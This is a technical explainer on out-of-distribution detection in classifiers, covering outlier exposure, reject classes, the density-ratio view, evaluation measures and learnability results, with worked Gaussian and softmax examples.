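# Out-of-distribution detection with known outliers or a reject class: methods, assumptions and failures

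## What is out-of-distribution detection, and what do outlier examples or a reject class add?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. Most research on it concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into a fixed list of classes, and most of that research concerns images. The usual way of training a classifier relies on the closed-world assumption that every future input will belong to one of the listed classes and come from the same source as the training examples. This assumption fails in use when people upload selfies to a food classifier, or when a self-driving car encounters objects that were not in its training set. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give both examples in their survey of the field, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and want the system to reject such inputs or hand them to a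 person instead of assigning them to a familiar class.

In-distribution inputs come from the distribution that supplied the labelled training data, and outliers come from any other distribution. The outliers that matter most here belong to none of the known classes. Neighbouring fields study nearly the same problem under other names. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attribute most of the differences to testing habits. For example, work on open-set recognition usually splits one dataset into known and unknown classes, while work on out-of-distribution detection takes the outliers from a different dataset. As Yang and colleagues note, extra training data is also discouraged by design in open-set recognition, so methods that use outlier examples mostly go under the name of out-of-distribution detection.

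### Why an airplane can come out as a cat

A neural-network classifier with K classes ends in K numbers called logits, one for each class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Every p_k is positive and together they add up to one, whatever the input. For a clear photograph of a cat, a classifier for cats and dogs might produce the logits 4 and 1, which become probabilities of 0.95 for cat and 0.05 for dog. A photograph of an airplane might produce −3 and −6, which is weak support for either animal, but the probabilities are again 0.95 and 0.05 because softmax depends only on the difference between logits. Softmax gives the probability of "cat" assuming the picture shows a cat or a dog, so it cannot assign any probability to "neither".

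Part of this problem is easy to fix. RBC Borealis' tutorial *Out-of-distribution II* describes a design that passes each logit through its own sigmoid, a function that maps a number to the range from 0 to 1, independently of the other logits. The airplane's logits then become about 0.05 and 0.002, and the design allows low values for every class.

That only works if the airplane produces low logits, which training does not ensure. A network trained to separate cats from dogs learns features (internal measurements of the image) that separate them. If an airplane shares a feature that marks cats, the classifier may confidently label it a cat, even though it looks nothing like one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses this as its central example. In the tutorial's simpler example, a classifier could distinguish jungle, desert and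 snow scenes by average colour alone (green, yellow and white). Its features would then not distinguish a white house from snow.

Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it dogs. The dogs landed among the cats in the feature space, and a score based on distance in that space separated dogs from the known classes barely better than chance. They also took four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and fitted a linear classifier to the features of images labeled as known or outlier. Even with these labels, the classifier could not cleanly separate the harder outliers from the known images. This test only measures what a linear classifier can extract from the features, but it suggests that much of the information needed to detect outliers is missing. Bigger networks with broader training data do better,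 but the gains are gradual. Given one known image and one outlier from a hard set, a linear classifier using the features of the largest model they tried would still mix up the two more than 5% of the time.

### Which differences count

A semantic shift in the data distribution introduces new classes, as when a cat-and-dog classifier receives an image of a fox. A covariate shift changes how the inputs look but not their correct labels. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) give the example of a classifier whose training images show dogs sitting on grass, and which then receives an image of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background.

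Under covariate shift, the classifier should normally still answer "dog". *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, therefore counts a blurry image of a dog as in-distribution. For medical images, however, Yang and colleagues allow that a model might do well to reject any image that departs from its training conditions, whether or not it shows a new class.

Detectors respond to both new classes and covariate shift. According to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), existing detectors relied mostly on covariate shift, although they were designed to detect new classes, so they could easily reject familiar objects in an unfamiliar style. A good score is therefore weaker evidence that a detector recognizes new classes when the benchmark's outliers also differ in style.

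Outliers are therefore divided into near outliers, which closely resemble the known classes, and far outliers, which do not. In the first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), near outliers differ from the known data only in class, while far outliers also differ in style. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues use photographs of other objects as near outliers and images of handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery as far outliers. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they found no such clear division and sorted the outlier sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. "Near" on ImageNet therefore partly means "difficult", so it is unsurprising that detectors do worse on near outliers there.

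### Scores, thresholds and two measures of success

Almost every detector gives each input a score that is higher when the input looks more like the training data, and rejects inputs whose score is below a threshold. The standard baseline, from Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), uses the maximum softmax probability as the score, which is the probability the classifier assigns to its top class. This baseline doesn't require retraining or outlier examples.

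Two measures are common in the literature. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random outlier. It is 0.5 for random scoring and 1 for perfect separation. FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better.

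A made-up example shows how AUROC and FPR95 differ. Of twenty in-distribution inputs, ten score 0.99, nine score 0.80 and one scores 0.55. Five outliers score 0.95, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. The outlier at 0.95 scores below ten of the in-distribution inputs, those at 0.70 and 0.60 score below nineteen each, and the last two score below all twenty. The in-distribution input therefore scores higher in 88 of the 100 possible pairs of one in-distribution input and one outlier, so the AUROC is 0.88. A threshold of 0.80 accepts nineteen of the twenty in-distribution inputs, which is 95%. It also accepts one of the five outliers, so the FPR95 is 20%.

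Some papers reverse the roles in FPR95. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats outliers as the positive class and reports the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers. Zhang and colleagues also count outliers as positive, while Li and colleagues fix the share of in-distribution inputs accepted at 95%. In the example above, the detector must catch all five outliers to reach 95%. This requires a threshold above 0.95, which ten of the twenty in-distribution inputs fall below, so the same detector now has an FPR95 of 50%. FPR95 figures are therefore not comparable between papers that use different conventions. AUROC does not have this problem, because swapping the classes and flipping the sign of the score leaves it unchanged.

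Neither measure accounts for how rare outliers are. If ten inputs in 10,000 are outliers, a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs produces about 500 false alarms and at most ten correct detections.

Hendrycks and Gimpel reported that the baseline had an AUROC of 0.95 for telling CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes, and 0.85 for telling handwritten digits from printed characters. Their digit classifier gave random noise an average top probability of 91%, but the AUROC was still 0.90 because real digits usually scored even higher. The top probability is therefore a poor measure of confidence but still useful for ranking inputs. In the 2023 benchmark, the baseline's AUROC for CIFAR-10 was 0.88 on near outliers and 0.91 on far outliers. For the full ImageNet, it was 0.76 and 0.85.

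These are respectable figures for a method that requires no extra work, and Li and colleagues still rank it among the competitive scores in 2025. But across the fourteen ImageNet models they tested, scores computed from the logits had an average FPR95 above 60%, so most outliers were accepted at that fixed threshold. They attribute this to the scores confusing uncertainty about which label applies with uncertainty about whether the input is in-distribution. The classifier may be unsure how to label an in-distribution photograph that shows several objects, yet confidently assign one label to an outlier. When they compared only such multi-object photographs with a hard outlier set, the AUROC was around 0.6.

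### The reject option and the reject class

The reject option, which lets a system withhold a prediction, usually by thresholding a score, is much older than out-of-distribution detection. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a recognition system with this option. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule for multiple classes. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, the expected loss from predicting the most probable class is one minus that class's probability. The system should therefore reject whenever the top probability is at most 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it rejects when the top probability is 0.8 or below.

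Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) point out in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* that Chow's rule and the maximum softmax probability baseline are the same procedure, though their purposes differ. Chow's rule is meant for hard cases among the known classes. It rightly rejects a blurred animal scored 0.55 cat and 0.45 dog, but it accepts the airplane, whose top probability is 0.95. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call the two purposes ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that thresholding the top probability can do arbitrarily badly at novelty rejection, even with perfect knowledge of the known classes. Suppose two known classes are equally likely at every input. The top probability is then 0.5 everywhere, so no threshold on it can pick out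 members of a missing third class. The best rule for outliers depends instead on the density ratio, which compares how likely an input is under the outlier distribution and under the in-distribution.

A reject class is an extra output, number K+1, added to a classifier with K known classes and trained on outliers that carry its label. A classifier for cats and dogs becomes one for cats, dogs and anything else. The probabilities still add up to one, but an airplane's probability can now go to the extra class. Training with outliers also encourages the classifier to keep features that distinguish the known classes from other things, which a threshold alone cannot do. Li and colleagues argue that the extra class works only if its training examples are representative of the outliers that will turn up later, but in driving, for example, each surprise is different.

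A reject class and a reject option are easy to confuse because some authors write a rejection as an additional label even when no training example carries it. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) does this, and assigns the label by thresholding the top class probability. The two methods can also be combined by thresholding the probability of the reject class. Outlier examples can also be used without a reject class. Outlier exposure keeps the classifier's K outputs and trains it to give near-uniform probabilities on outliers, while a binary discriminator is trained only to separate in-distribution data from outliers, without distinguishing among the known classes.

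### What a method may have to go on

The methods differ most in the information about outliers they require. Each kind of information comes with an assumption about the test outliers, which are the outliers the detector will receive in evaluation or in use.

| Information about outliers | Typical use | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled samples of the test outliers | Train a reject class or a binary discriminator | Later outliers come from the same distribution as the samples |
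| Auxiliary outliers of another kind | Outlier exposure or a reject class | Whatever separates the known classes from these outliers also separates them from the test outliers |
| Unlabelled mixture of in-distribution data and outliers (wild data) | Work out which inputs are outliers while training the detector | The mixture holds enough outliers of the kind that will keep arriving, and the method can find them without labels |
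| Synthetic outliers | Generate examples around the edges of the known classes | Real outliers fall where the generated ones do, or beyond them |
| Nothing | Threshold a score from the ordinary classifier | Outliers score lower even though training involved only the known classes |

If a model can train on labelled samples of the same kinds of outliers it will later face, the task becomes close to ordinary classification. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (May 2026), an evaluation on plant diseases, treats a reject class trained this way as a rough upper bound on what is achievable, and calls the assumption that such samples are available "strong but operationally demanding". In factories, for example, recordings of healthy machines are plentiful, but defects are rare and varied. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives this as an example of a setting where even a large, diverse collection of stand-in outliers is hard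 to get.

Auxiliary outliers, such as photographs from the web, are the usual compromise because they are easy to collect and improve detection. In the 2023 benchmark, outlier exposure raised the AUROC on near outliers for CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, from the baseline's 0.80 to 0.88. The training outliers shared no class with the test outliers, but they came from ImageNet, as did one of the two near-outlier test sets, which may have helped. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the gain on near outliers was less than 0.02, and the baseline was slightly better on far outliers. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes one way the assumption breaks: when the auxiliary outliers come from a different dataset, the model can learn the difference in style between the datasets instead of the difference in class.

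Wild data avoid much of this mismatch because they come from the inputs a classifier receives in service. Collecting them takes almost no effort, but they are unlabelled. Synthetic outliers don't need to be collected, but they have to be realistic enough for the classifier to learn something useful from them. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before.

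Fewer methods belong in the last row of the table than it seems, because some train on in-distribution data alone but then use a validation set of outliers to choose their settings. The tutorial lists ODIN, a refinement of the softmax baseline with two adjustable settings, and OpenGAN, which uses outliers to decide when to stop training. If the validation outliers come from the same distribution as the test outliers, such a method belongs in the first row.

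## What is the best possible detector when the outliers are known, and when they are not?

A detector splits all possible inputs into a region to accept and a region to reject. Its two possible errors are rejecting an in-distribution input (a false alarm) and accepting an outlier (a miss). Someone who knows the exact distributions of both in-distribution inputs and outliers can draw the best possible boundary between the two regions.

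### The density ratio

Let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the probability densities of an input x under the in-distribution and the outlier distribution. Suppose the detector may reject at most 5% of in-distribution inputs. The 5% works like a budget. Adding a small patch around x to the rejected region costs an amount proportional to p_in(x) and catches outliers in proportion to p_out(x). The best way to spend the budget is to start with the inputs that have the highest density ratio,

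r(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x),

and to continue down the ranking until the budget runs out. This is the Neyman-Pearson lemma. Kalan and Kpotufe (2024), in *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification*, give it as the rule that no other can beat at any permitted false-alarm rate, under mild conditions.

To prove this, let A be the region where r(x) exceeds a number λ, with λ chosen so that A contains exactly 5% of in-distribution inputs. Let B be any other region that contains at most 5% of them. The quantity p_out(x) − λp_in(x) is positive everywhere in A and zero or negative everywhere else, so its total over A is at least its total over B. A also contains at least as many in-distribution inputs as B, so it must contain at least as many outliers.

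In practice nobody knows the two densities, but a binary discriminator can learn the ratio from samples. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set out the connection. Let π be the share of outliers in the training data, and let q be the discriminator's probability that x is in-distribution. Training with the usual cross-entropy loss costs −log q for an in-distribution input and −log(1 − q) for an outlier. Around x, the two kinds of input turn up in the proportions a = (1 − π)p_in(x) and b = πp_out(x), so the average loss there is −a log q − b log(1 − q). Setting the derivative to zero gives q = a/(a + b), which is the posterior probability

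p(in|x) = (1 − π)p_in(x) / [(1 − π)p_in(x) + πp_out(x)] = 1 / [1 + r(x)π/(1 − π)].

For any value of π, this posterior falls as r(x) rises, so it ranks inputs in the same order as the density ratio. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on that order. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that two scores have equal AUROC for every pair of distributions exactly when one is a strictly increasing function of the other, and that such scores also have equal FPR95. A perfectly trained discriminator therefore has the same AUROC whether outliers made up 1% or 50% of its training data. Kliger and Fleishman (2018) point out in *Novelty Detection with GAN* that mixing some in-distribution data into the outliers would not change the ranking either, which makes unlabelled mixtures usable.

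The best threshold depends on π, the fraction of inputs that are outliers. To minimize errors, a detector should reject x when p(in|x) is below one half, or equivalently when r(x) is above (1 − π)/π. This threshold is 1 if half the inputs are outliers and 99 if one in a hundred is. If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold drops to a tenth of its value. A discriminator trained on equal numbers of in-distribution inputs and outliers still ranks inputs correctly when outliers are rare, but a threshold of one half on its output rejects far too many inputs. Setting the threshold so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass doesn't require knowing π, but it doesn't establish whether 5% is a sensible false-alarm rate.

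All this assumes a discriminator with unlimited data. With a limited sample, density ratios are hard to estimate in high dimensions. Kalan and Kpotufe note that in the worst case the error shrinks only like n^(−1/O(d)) for n samples in d dimensions, and even a small CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 dimensions. The rate improves if few inputs have a ratio close to the threshold. What a real network learns from outlier examples depends on its architecture and training as well as on the ratio.

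### A worked example on a line

Let in-distribution inputs be single numbers from N(0, 1), the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the auxiliary outliers come from N(4, 1). The logarithm of the density ratio is

log r(x) = −(x − 4)²/2 + x²/2 = 4x − 8.

If the training data are half outliers, 4x − 8 is also the log odds that x is an outlier, and a discriminator with one weight and one constant can represent it exactly. The odds are even at x = 2, so rejecting everything above 2 makes the fewest errors. If only 100 of 10,000 inputs are outliers, the cut at 2 produces about 225 false alarms and 2 misses. The log odds become 4x − 8 − log 99, which moves the best cut to about 3.15, where there are 8 false alarms and 20 misses.

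With a budget of 5%, the detector rejects x above 1.645 and catches 99% of the outliers from N(4, 1). Its AUROC is 0.998.

The same rule is also optimal against many outliers it was not trained on. For outliers from N(a, 1), the log ratio is ax − a²/2, which rises with x for every positive a. Rejecting x above 1.645 is therefore optimal at this budget against both N(2, 1) and N(10, 1), although it catches only 64% of the outliers from N(2, 1). So auxiliary outliers don't have to look like the test outliers, as long as both lead to the same ranking. A result by Kalan and Kpotufe covers the extreme case where the in-distribution is known and every candidate rule has the form "reject above some value". No outlier samples are needed in that case, because the largest rejection region within the budget is always best.

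The detector catches practically none of the outliers from N(−4, 1), and its AUROC of 0.002 is far worse than random scoring. At x = −4, a typical value for this group, the log odds of being an outlier are −24, so the discriminator assigns odds of about 26 billion to one that the point is in-distribution. The discriminator learned the correct ratio for its training outliers, but that ratio keeps falling as x decreases.

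The obvious repair is to train on an equal mixture of both groups. The density ratio then becomes

r(x) = e^(−8)(e^(4x) + e^(−4x))/2,

which grows with the distance from 0 in either direction. The 5% budget now goes half to each side, and the detector rejects anything above 1.96 or below −1.96. This takes a discriminator that can bend. One with a single weight on x would learn a weight of zero, because the two groups pull it equally in opposite directions.

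| Test outliers | Trained on N(4, 1) only | Trained on both groups |
|---|---|---|
| N(4, 1) | 99.1% caught, AUROC 0.998 | 97.9% caught, AUROC 0.995 |
| N(2, 1) | 63.9% caught, AUROC 0.921 | 51.6% caught, AUROC 0.855 |
| N(−4, 1) | 0.0% caught, AUROC 0.002 | 97.9% caught, AUROC 0.995 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.0% caught, AUROC 0.500 | 0.0% caught, AUROC 0.063 |

The second group of training outliers fixes the blind spot on the left, but makes detection slightly worse on the right and reduces it more for the nearer outliers at 2. For outliers packed closely around 0, AUROC drops from 0.5 to 0.063, because the new detector rates points in the middle of the bell curve as the least likely to be outliers.

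A detector designed with knowledge of these central outliers could do better. The best rule within the budget would reject x between −0.063 and 0.063 and catch 47% of them. No detector could catch more within that budget, because in-distribution inputs also fall in the middle and a detector can't tell from x alone which distribution an input came from. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves more generally that perfect detection is impossible whenever the two distributions overlap.

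Something similar happens with real image features. Li and colleagues restricted a detector that measures distance in an ImageNet classifier's feature space to the 32 directions that worked best for one outlier dataset. Detection improved on that dataset but became clearly worse on photographs of textures and of plants and animals. The useful directions depended on the outliers and could not be found from in-distribution data alone.

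### Why density estimation is no escape

One way to avoid picking the wrong outliers is to train without any, by estimating p_in(x) and rejecting inputs where this density is low. In the example, this gives the same rule as training on both groups, since the bell curve is lowest far from 0. This method seems to assume nothing about outliers.

However, thresholding the density p_in(x) implicitly assumes that the outliers are uniform noise. If they are, p_out(x) is constant, so the density ratio is that constant divided by p_in(x), and ranking inputs by the ratio is equivalent to ranking them by density. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that thresholding a density amounts to training a discriminator against uniform noise. For images, uniform noise means choosing every pixel at random, which looks like television static. They see little reason to expect that a discriminator between photographs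 and static would have learned much about photographs of other things.

A density is always relative to some reference distribution μ. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) calls an input anomalous when its density relative to μ is at most some level ρ. The paper turns anomaly detection into classification by labelling the real data as positive and drawing negative examples from μ, with positives making up a share 1/(1 + ρ) of the total. The probability of "positive" is then above one half exactly where the density is above ρ. Which inputs count as anomalies therefore depends on the choice of μ as much as on the threshold. Common methods such as Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour density estimates implicitly take μ to be uniform. A collection of auxiliary outliers also serves as μ, but the choice is explicit, so people can inspect it and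 debate whether it is the right one.

Uniform noise is not a neutral choice, because which distribution is uniform depends on the coordinates used to describe the input. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) consider invertible changes of coordinates, which lose no information but lower the density where they spread points out and raise it where they crowd points together. In the example, suppose each x is replaced by the share of the bell curve that lies below it. In-distribution inputs are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, their density is 1 everywhere, and a density threshold cannot tell any input from any other. Le Lan and Dinh also construct coordinates that reverse the original ranking of inputs by density. The density ratio does not change, because the stretching factor appears in both densities and cancels.

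Image density models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath blame this failure on poor estimation. They argue that nobody would expect a house number to appear among CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, even in infinitely many samples, so a correct model would give it a density of zero. Le Lan and Dinh hold that even a perfect model can fail. The two arguments are compatible because Le Lan and Dinh assume that the in-distribution density is positive everywhere. If it is instead zero on the outliers, it stays zero in any coordinates, and a perfect model detects all of them. This guarantee does not extend to a model that estimates the density from a finite sample, because it may give outliers a positive value.

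When the distributions overlap, a more accurate density can be worse at detecting outliers. Suppose in-distribution inputs follow N(0, 1), but a density model centres the bell curve at −4. With its threshold set to reject 5% of in-distribution inputs, the model rejects x above 1.645 and below −9.6, though almost no inputs fall below −9.6. It catches 99.1% of outliers from N(4, 1), while the true density catches 97.9% at the same rejection rate. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath show that this can happen whenever an error in the density mimics the density ratio. Good detection on a particular outlier set is therefore weak evidence for a good density model.

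### No score works against every outlier distribution

Some researchers responded by rejecting inputs with unusually high density as well as those with low density. This makes some sense in high dimensions, because samples from a Gaussian almost never land near its centre, even though the density is highest there. Such a test could catch outliers concentrated near the centre, but it must miss others, because every score misses some.

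Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove this for scores computed from full knowledge of the in-distribution. A score reduces an input to one number, so many inputs normally share the same score. An outlier distribution escapes detection if it has the same distribution of scores and differs only in which inputs occur at each score. For example, suppose the in-distribution is N(0, 1), whose density is the same at x and −x, and the outliers are draws from N(0, 1) with the minus signs removed. The outliers are all positive, so their distribution is different, but their densities under N(0, 1) are distributed exactly like those of in-distribution inputs. Any threshold on density that rejects 5% of in-distribution inputs also rejects 5% of these outliers, which is no better than chance. The test with an upper and a lower limit on density fails in the same way.

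Scores based on an estimated density ratio are optimal if the ratio uses the right outlier distribution, but they perform worse against other outlier distributions.

### When can a detector be learned without outlier examples?

No detector can handle every kind of outlier, so learning theorists have asked which restrictions on the outliers would make detection possible. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the most extensive treatment. The learner trains on labelled in-distribution samples and no outliers. It must then classify inputs from a mixture in which an unknown share α are outliers, assigning each input to one of K in-distribution classes or to class K + 1, which means "outlier". The in-distribution and outlier distributions are assumed to be a pair from a known family. Detection is learnable for that family if, as the number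 of samples grows, the learner's expected error approaches the lowest that its allowed classifiers can achieve, at a rate that holds for every pair in the family.

Fang and colleagues derive a necessary condition. The lowest achievable error on the mixture must equal

(1 − α) × (lowest error on in-distribution inputs) + α × (lowest error on outliers)

for every α. In other words, doing well on outliers must not require any sacrifice on in-distribution inputs. The reason is that the training samples contain no trace of α. The learner returns the same classifier whatever α is, and the expected error of that classifier is a straight line in α. If it approaches the lowest achievable error for every α, that lowest error has to be a straight line as well.

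This condition is hard to meet, and even the bell-curve example fails it. A detector that accepts everything makes no errors on N(0, 1), and one that rejects everything makes none on N(4, 1). The lowest error on each distribution is therefore zero, but the best detector still misclassifies 2.3% of an equal mixture of the two. So detection is not learnable in this sense even when the family contains a single pair of distributions with an achievable AUROC of 0.998. Learning fails here because the proportion of outliers is unknown.

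Fang and colleagues therefore repeat the analysis for AUROC, which does not depend on the proportion of outliers. The corresponding condition is that the best AUROC against a mixture of two outlier distributions must equal the average of the best AUROCs against each alone, weighted by their shares. The example also fails this condition if the family includes both N(4, 1) and N(−4, 1). The best AUROC is 0.998 against either distribution alone but 0.995 against an equal mixture, since no single score is ideal for both.

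Their impossibility theorems follow from such conflicts. If the family contains every possible pair of distributions, detection is not learnable under either measure, unless the set of classifiers or scores is so limited that there is nothing to choose between. Detection can remain unlearnable even if known inputs and outliers never overlap. For this case, the theorems use the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a set of classifiers can label in every possible way. A finite VC dimension guarantees success in ordinary learning with examples of all classes, but it leads to failure in outlier detection without outlier examples, under two mild assumptions: any input could be rejected by some allowed classifier, and there is no limit to how many inputs a classifier may accept. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension.

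Fang and colleagues also find cases where learning is possible:

- With no overlap and a finite number of possible inputs, a detector for a single known class is learnable if the allowed classifiers include practically every way of dividing the inputs (and, under mild assumptions, only then). For fully connected networks, learning without overlap requires a finite input space.
- With a finite number of possible in-distributions, detection is learnable exactly when each of them has one classifier that is close to optimal on its own inputs and on all the outlier distributions that might accompany it.

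Digital images form a finite set, but in CIFAR-10's format that set has 256^3,072 members, so we can conclude little about a realistic sample from finiteness alone. The condition in the second case is more useful because it can hold when outliers differ clearly from the known images in both content and style. Fang and colleagues take this as theoretical support for detecting far outliers, but they do not expect any one algorithm to work everywhere.

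### How many samples, and can anyone know in advance?

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider these results too pessimistic, given how well detectors do on benchmarks. They distinguish uniform from non-uniform learnability. Under uniform learnability, one number of samples, fixed in advance for a given accuracy and confidence, is enough for every case in the family. Under non-uniform learnability, the learner may keep drawing samples until it has enough, and harder cases may take more. It will eventually finish, but the number of samples it will need isn't known in advance.

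Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that no learner can succeed uniformly when the family of possible cases is rich enough. For every size, there must be some set of points of that size for which the family includes every division into known inputs and outliers. The family must also allow any probability distribution over those regions. The proof uses a classical idea. Suppose 1,000 samples were enough. Take a million such points, assign each at random to the known inputs or the outliers, and spread the probability evenly within each group. The 1,000 samples identify at most 1,000 known inputs. The learner has no information about almost all the remaining points, so it will get about half of them wrong whatever it decides. The same argument works for a million samples if the set of points is larger.

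Garov and Chaudhuri prove that non-uniform learning also fails if the only assumption is that in-distribution inputs and outliers never overlap. After any finite sample, outliers could still lie in any of the gaps between the sampled points. A learner that accepts inputs in these gaps risks accepting all the outliers, and one that rejects them may reject nearly every new in-distribution input. No rule can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) in all such cases, where α is the fraction of inputs that are outliers. With one outlier in ten inputs, that bound is 9%, while simply accepting everything gives an error of 10%. Their proof needs only detectors that accept the whole interval from 0 to 1 except for one point, a set with VC dimension 1. This disproves a conjecture from the 2022 version of Fang and colleagues' work that a finite VC dimension would be enough if the allowed detectors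 include a perfect one.

If every outlier is known to be more than a distance τ from every possible in-distribution input, a detector can accept everything within τ of a training sample without ever accepting an outlier. More samples enlarge the accepted region, so the false alarm rate approaches zero. If the size of the in-distribution region also has a known limit, so does the number of samples needed to reach a given false alarm rate. For example, if the region has length 10 and the gap is 1, the region can be cut into ten pieces of length 1, and a single sample in a piece is enough to accept all of it. After 370 samples, the pieces without a sample hold less than 1% of in-distribution inputs on average. In ten dimensions, a region ten times as wide as the gap needs at least ten billion such pieces, so the guarantee quickly loses its practical value as the dimension grows.

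| Assumption in Garov and Chaudhuri | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| Known minimum gap | Yes | If the in-distribution region has a known size limit |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities varies smoothly | Yes | If the in-distribution region has a known size limit |
| No overlap, convex in-distribution region (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
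| The same, and the in-distribution has a density | Yes | No |

Assuming a smooth density allows outliers to come arbitrarily close to the known inputs. A density that changes gradually must be low near the boundary where it reaches zero, so few inputs lie in the region where outliers and known inputs are hard to tell apart. But the learner must know in advance how smooth the density is, and nobody knows this for photographs.

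### What outlier examples add in theory

Detection with a single known class is a case of learning from positive examples only, and the newest results come from the theory of that problem. After seeing some known inputs, a learner can safely accept only the points that every rule consistent with the sample accepts. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) recall in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* the classical result that, if the learner may return any region, this strategy works exactly when the allowed rules, together with all finite intersections of them, have finite VC dimension. They prove that further conditions apply if the learner must return one of the allowed rules. For that case, Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) show in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot always settle whether learning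 is possible without randomness.

The classical result shows precisely what outlier examples contribute in one case. Suppose known inputs and outliers lie on opposite sides of an unknown straight line in the plane. With examples from both sides, finding the line is among the easiest problems in machine learning, because lines have a VC dimension of 3. Learning from known inputs alone depends instead on the VC dimension of intersections of half-planes. These include all convex polygons, which can pick out any subset of any number of points on a circle, so their VC dimension is infinite and no learner can find the line reliably. Garov and Chaudhuri show that the cautious strategy, which accepts only the polygon spanned by the samples, can reject nearly all known inputs if they lie mostly along a curve.

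With labelled outliers, the ordinary guarantee holds again for lines and for any other set of rules with a finite VC dimension. But it covers only outliers from the same distribution as the labelled examples. The detector trained on outliers from N(4, 1) met the guarantee and still accepted nearly everything from N(−4, 1).

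## How does outlier exposure work?

Outlier exposure adds a second term to a classifier's training loss. The first term trains the classifier to pick the right class for labelled in-distribution data. The second trains it to give every class the same probability on auxiliary outliers, which need no class labels. At test time the detector still uses the maximum softmax probability as its score. With K classes this score cannot fall below 1/K, and training moves the scores of outliers towards that minimum.

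For a labelled input x of class y and an auxiliary outlier x′, the loss is

−log p_y(x) + λ × [−(log p_1(x′) + … + log p_K(x′)) / K],

averaged over both datasets. The first part is ordinary cross-entropy, which is zero when the classifier gives the right class a probability of 1. The part in square brackets is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction for the outlier. It reaches its minimum, log K, when all K probabilities equal 1/K, and it grows without limit as any one of them approaches zero. The number λ sets how much the outliers count.

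Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) proposed this loss before it was called "outlier exposure", naming it the "confidence loss" in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*. They wrote the second term as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The divergence differs from the cross-entropy only by the constant log K, so both versions train a network the same way.

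### What one outlier does to the logits

In terms of logits, the outlier term is log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)) minus the average logit. Its derivative with respect to z_k is p_k − 1/K. Training therefore lowers the logit of any class whose probability is above 1/K and raises the others.

Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and trucks receives an airplane as an auxiliary outlier and produces the logits 3, 1 and −1. One step of gradient descent on the outlier term, with a step size of 1, has this effect:

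| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit before | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Probability before | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Derivative, p_k − 1/3 | 0.533 | −0.216 | −0.317 |
| Logit after | 2.47 | 1.22 | −0.68 |
| Probability after | 0.752 | 0.215 | 0.032 |

The outlier term falls from 2.14 to 1.75. More steps would bring it down to log 3, or about 1.10, where all three logits equal 1. The average logit stays at 1 because the derivatives add up to zero.

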